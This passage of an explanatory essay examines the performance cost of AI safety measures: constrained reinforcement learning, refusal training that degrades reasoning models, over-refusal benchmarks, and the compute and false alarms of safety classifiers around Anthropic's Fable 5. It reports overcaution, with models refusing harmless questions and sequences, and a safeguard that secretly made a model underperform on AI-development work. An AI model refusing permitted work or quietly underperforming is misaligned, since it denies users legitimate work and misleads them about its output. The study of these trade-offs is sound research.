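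Tomilin and colleagues compared other people's methods, and their results make instability look less serious. When they tried different settings on two tasks, three of the main methods nearly always finished within about 1.5 of the limit of 25, but the reward depended heavily on the settings. An engineer who tried one of these methods with the usual settings could easily have got a safe agent that earned little reward, and might have described this as either bad training or lost reward. It is therefore hard, even in principle, to separate the two explanations by asking people what went wrong.

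Ray and colleagues responded to critics who had a different objection to constraints. The critics argued that somebody still has to define harm, and a mistake in the definition can make the agent unsafe, so constraints might be "moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it." This is a good reason to prefer learning from human feedback, but it can't explain why engineers preferred penalties, which also need a definition of harm.

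Choosing the limits is another difficulty. Kim and colleagues took many of their limits from the motors' specifications, but they set two others by looking at training results. A bad choice can greatly reduce reward. When Tomilin and colleagues tightened the limit from 25 to 15, the agent lost much more reward than it gained when they loosened it to 35.

Constrained agents also do harm while they are learning. On the block-pushing and circling tasks, every method that Tomilin and colleagues tracked broke the limit noticeably during training, because an agent has to discover what is unsafe before it can avoid it. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) reduced such violations without losing reward by restricting each update to policies predicted to be safe. Violations during training could well have put off anyone who wanted to train a real machine. But most engineers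 train robots in simulation, where a collision harms nobody, and Kim and colleagues set the problem aside for that reason.

The most likely explanation is that penalties were easier and often good enough. Every reinforcement learning system already has a reward, and subtracting something from it for each collision takes one line of code. In *CRAX*, a plain penalty with no tuning kept the agent within the limit on 88% of the easiest tasks but only 25% of the hardest. Engineers with easy tasks therefore had little to gain by switching to constrained methods. There was more reason to switch for difficult problems, such as the walking robots of Kim and of Chane-Sane, which had dozens of demands to balance.

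### A survey and a trial

A survey could at least establish how common the fear is. Researchers would ask teams that train robots or control systems how they handle safety and why, before showing them a list of possible reasons. They would then ask each team to estimate how much reward it would lose under a given constraint. The sample would have to include teams that had never tried constraints and teams that had tried them and given up. Where possible, the researchers would also ask for design documents from the time of the decision.

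But people who say they fear losing reward might still not switch if they learned that the loss was small. To test this, a trial could measure how much reward a well-tuned constrained method would lose on a team's own task, and give that measurement to a randomly chosen half of the teams. A separate random draw would choose half of all the teams to receive a ready-made version of the method that works with their existing code. A year later, the researchers would count how many teams in each group had made constraints their default.

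If fear of lost reward is the main obstacle, the measurement should increase adoption even among teams that have to write the code themselves, provided the measured loss is small. If difficulty of use is the main obstacle, the ready-made version should increase adoption even without a measurement. If a given kind of help raised the share of teams adopting constraints from 10% to 30%, about 124 teams would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each team would also have to report the hours it spent on tuning, because Kim's results suggest that constraints save the most there.

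## Whether safety training costs today's AI models ability

Anthropic's largest models of 2022 lost little or nothing on standard tests when the company trained them on human feedback. That result may not hold for newer models and safety methods. Developers now sell *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and train them to refuse dangerous requests.

### What 1,000 refusals did to three reasoning models

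In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three reasoning models that other teams had made from the same language model, Qwen-32B-instruct. Learning to reason had made the models less safe. The original model gave harmful answers to 17% of 1,000 harmful questions, while the reasoning models did so for 30% to 60%.

Huang and colleagues trained each reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers, going through the set five times. They tried two sets: DirectRefusal, in which every answer was a short stock thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, compiled by another team, in which long reasoning came first. They measured ability on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of doctoral-level science.

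| | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1: correct on GPQA | 58.6% | 35.4% | 51.5% |
| s1.1: harmful answers | 60.4% | 0.8% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek-32B: correct on GPQA | 55.6% | 40.4% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-32B: harmful answers | 50.7% | 6.3% | 42.1% |
| LIMO: correct on GPQA | 49.5% | 34.8% | 41.4% |
| LIMO: harmful answers | 29.5% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

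s1.1's average score on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after ten minutes of safety training with DirectRefusal. This was lower than the 40.8% scored by the original model, which had not been trained to reason.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But their results suggest that the training examples caused at least part of the loss. LIMO lost 8 points after training on SafeChain and became no safer, so it can't have exchanged ability for safety. DeepSeek-32B lost only 1 point from the same examples, though it became only slightly safer. A larger DeepSeek model had written those examples, and Huang and colleagues suspect that examples do less damage when they resemble what the model being trained would have written.

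The experiment was also harsher than a company's usual process, because the models were trained only on answering harmful questions. OpenAI had found with InstructGPT that mixing ordinary text into the training recovers much of the lost ability.

### Training methods that lose less

*ThinkSafe* (2026) builds on the idea that safety training does less damage to a model's abilities when the examples are familiar to it. Other methods often train a model on safe answers from a larger one. *ThinkSafe* instead steers the model towards refusing harmful questions, then trains it on the reasoning it produces. The paper reports a good balance of safety and reasoning on models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

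Another method, RPSA, freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA and cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance between safety and ability. But in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the short answers reduced ability the most, so length alone probably doesn't explain the loss.

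Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on safety examples and reasoning problems together in *SAVeR²*. At each step they calculated which changes to the model would improve safety and which would improve reasoning. When the two conflicted, they removed the conflicting part of the safety change. Suppose a model had only two parameters. Safety training would raise the first by 3 and lower the second by 1, while reasoning training would raise only the second. The method would still raise the first by 3 but no longer lower the second.

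Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, such safety changes can't reduce reasoning ability. The remaining loss is small if each training step is small. But the proof covers only the reasoning problems used in the calculation. The method picks the problems that conflict least with safety training, so abilities that conflict more with it could still get worse.

They define the safety tax as the drop in a model's average reasoning score, or zero if the score rises. By this definition their 14-billion-parameter model had no safety tax, since its average on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge rose from 73.4 to 73.8. A 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning average fell from 65.5 to 64.8, while its average on safety tests rose from 44 to 93. That reasoning average includes a larger drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 39.8 to 33.7.

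Five rival methods that Sun and colleagues tested lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score by 2 to 6 points. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing best, but even the losses they reported for its rivals are far smaller than the 31 points s1.1 lost after DirectRefusal training. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differ.

### Refusing harmless questions

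After safety training, Sun and colleagues' model kept most of its ability but refused 48% of harmless questions, up from 5%. Adding harmless questions to the training lowered the refusal rate to 22%, but the average score on two safety tests also fell, from 99 to 96. Judging by the safety scores, the version with nearly unchanged ability appears to be the one that refused 48%.

Yoon and colleagues pointed out that ability tests, which count correct answers, rarely trigger refusals. Researchers therefore also use *over-refusal* tests, which count how often a model refuses harmless questions that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. Two common tests are XSTest, with 250 handwritten safe questions, and OR-Bench, with 80,000.

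The refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) has a language model label each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and counts both kinds of refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) told human judges to count replies as refusals even if they look helpful but withhold the main information. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help" would miss those replies.

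The answer also depends on which questions count as harmless. Huang and colleagues give a request for "the f word in Spanish" as an example of a harmful question. A model that refuses it scores as safer on their test, but someone learning Spanish might call the refusal unnecessary.

The older over-refusal tests no longer reveal much about the best models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found these tests nearly saturated. Specialists can still run into many refusals. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused harmless requests more often when told that they were doing criminal legal work.

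Anthropic's models differed greatly in how often they refused to screen harmless biological sequences for hazards. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 38% of harmless sequences and 83% of toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused only 7% of the harmless sequences and 76% of the toxins, and the difference in toxin refusals could be due to chance. A model can therefore be about as cautious with toxins as Sonnet 5 while refusing far less harmless work.

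### The cost of separate filters

Developers also run *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that check requests and the model's answers, blocking dangerous ones. A classifier leaves the model unchanged, but it uses extra computing power and blocks some harmless requests.

Anthropic's first prototype classifiers blocked too many harmless requests and needed too much computing to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved version that used 23.7% more computing and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which could be due to chance.

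Experts encounter far more false alarms than that average suggests. The full paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports false alarms on 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but on 26% of those in GPQA, an expert-level test. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms, so the paper attributes most of the problem to the classifiers' limited knowledge of chemistry.

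Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the compute the filters needed by checking most conversations only lightly. In one design, a small classifier read every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a larger classifier that used three times as much compute. Together, the two used about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on every conversation (1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43).

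They then replaced the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple calculation on numbers that the language model already produces as it reads and writes, so it adds almost no computation. With the probe and newer classifiers, the whole system needed less than 4% of the computation of the 2025 version. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites work showing that combining a probe with a language model keeps most of the language model's accuracy while using little more computation than the probe alone.

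Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its new filter requires about 1% more computing. Before letting the filter interrupt users, Cunningham and colleagues ran it in the background on a month of real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of harmless requests.

### What developers say about the costs

Cunningham and colleagues gave the clearest statement that a safety method's drawbacks hindered its use. They wrote that the 2025 filter's computing demands and refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system, but they did not say whether or for how long this delayed its use.

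According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model instead. It did so because waiting for more precise filters would have delayed the release by "weeks or months."

Anthropic also spent staff time on safeguards, which is part of what Leike calls the development tax. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the month before launch, the company moved people from other teams to double the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards. At the end of June, it announced a new filter that it knew would flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

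Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or passed them to the weaker model. On one test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

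Anthropic did change one safeguard, which had secretly made Fable 5 less effective at some work on developing advanced AI. After protests, it apologized, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and began telling users when it sent such a request to a weaker model. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Anthropic kept the restriction, so this is not an example of a company abandoning a safety method because it reduced performance.

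Anthropic's next release provided an unusually direct measurement of how safeguards affect performance. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Mythos has looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a programming test. Anthropic gives no margin of error for this test, but the standard error on a related test was about 4 points for each model, so chance could account for some or all of the gap. Mythos has safeguards too, so the comparison does not show how an unrestricted model would score.

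OpenAI says in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. But before the launch, according to Notebookcheck, it conceded that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than it wanted. Both can be true, because the first statement is about the model's replies and the second also covers separate monitoring that can interrupt a task. OpenAI also planned to offer the most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a group of testers at first, so everyone else would have to wait for them.

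### How quickly the costs fell

The extra computing that Anthropic's filters required fell from 23.7% to about 1% in less than a year. After two months, Fable 5's biology filters sent about 85% fewer requests to the weaker model, and by September programmers could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from its cybersecurity filters. By comparison, NHTSA took almost two decades after the 1978 court ruling to require anti-lock brakes on trucks again.

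Anthropic could measure these side effects on its own products and traffic, while much of the published evidence on lost reasoning comes from researchers testing public models. Those researchers used different models and tests, so their results don't show how quickly the loss has shrunk in products people use. Frequent measurement probably helped Anthropic improve its filters, because it could see which harmless requests they blocked and retrain the filters.

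But the filters were also easier to improve than brakes, because a company can replace software without recalling anything and Anthropic had deliberately started with very broad biology filters. Some of the drop in cybersecurity interruptions came from Anthropic changing its rules to let Fable users look for software vulnerabilities. Professional biologists gained much less than people with everyday health questions, because Fable 5.1 still sends questions about biological research to a weaker model.

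### How to tell whether a cost is inherent

Researchers could test whether refusals themselves damage reasoning by adding a control to Huang and colleagues' experiment. They would train another copy of each model on 1,000 harmless questions, with equally short stock thoughts before ordinary answers. If this copy lost as much ability as the safety-trained one, the cause would be the stock thoughts or the narrow training. If it lost much less, the refusals would be the more likely cause.

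Even then, a different way of teaching refusals might avoid the loss. To show that the loss is inherent, researchers would have to compare many well-tuned training methods at the same level of safety and rate of false refusals. An inherent loss should remain under the best method, on tests that none of the methods had used in training, and should not disappear in larger models. *SAVeR²* is evidence against a large inherent loss of average reasoning ability, but because of its high rate of false refusals, it does not show whether a model can be equally safe without becoming less useful.

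A filter that receives only the request will inevitably make some false refusals. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about growing a virus, and 999 are developing vaccines while one is planning an attack. However capable the filter is, it can't tell them apart, so refusing the attacker means refusing the 999 researchers too. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

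A company can reduce this loss by checking who its users are. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, again offers one model in two versions and invites organizations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted one. This adds work for legitimate researchers, who must apply, and for the company, which must check them.
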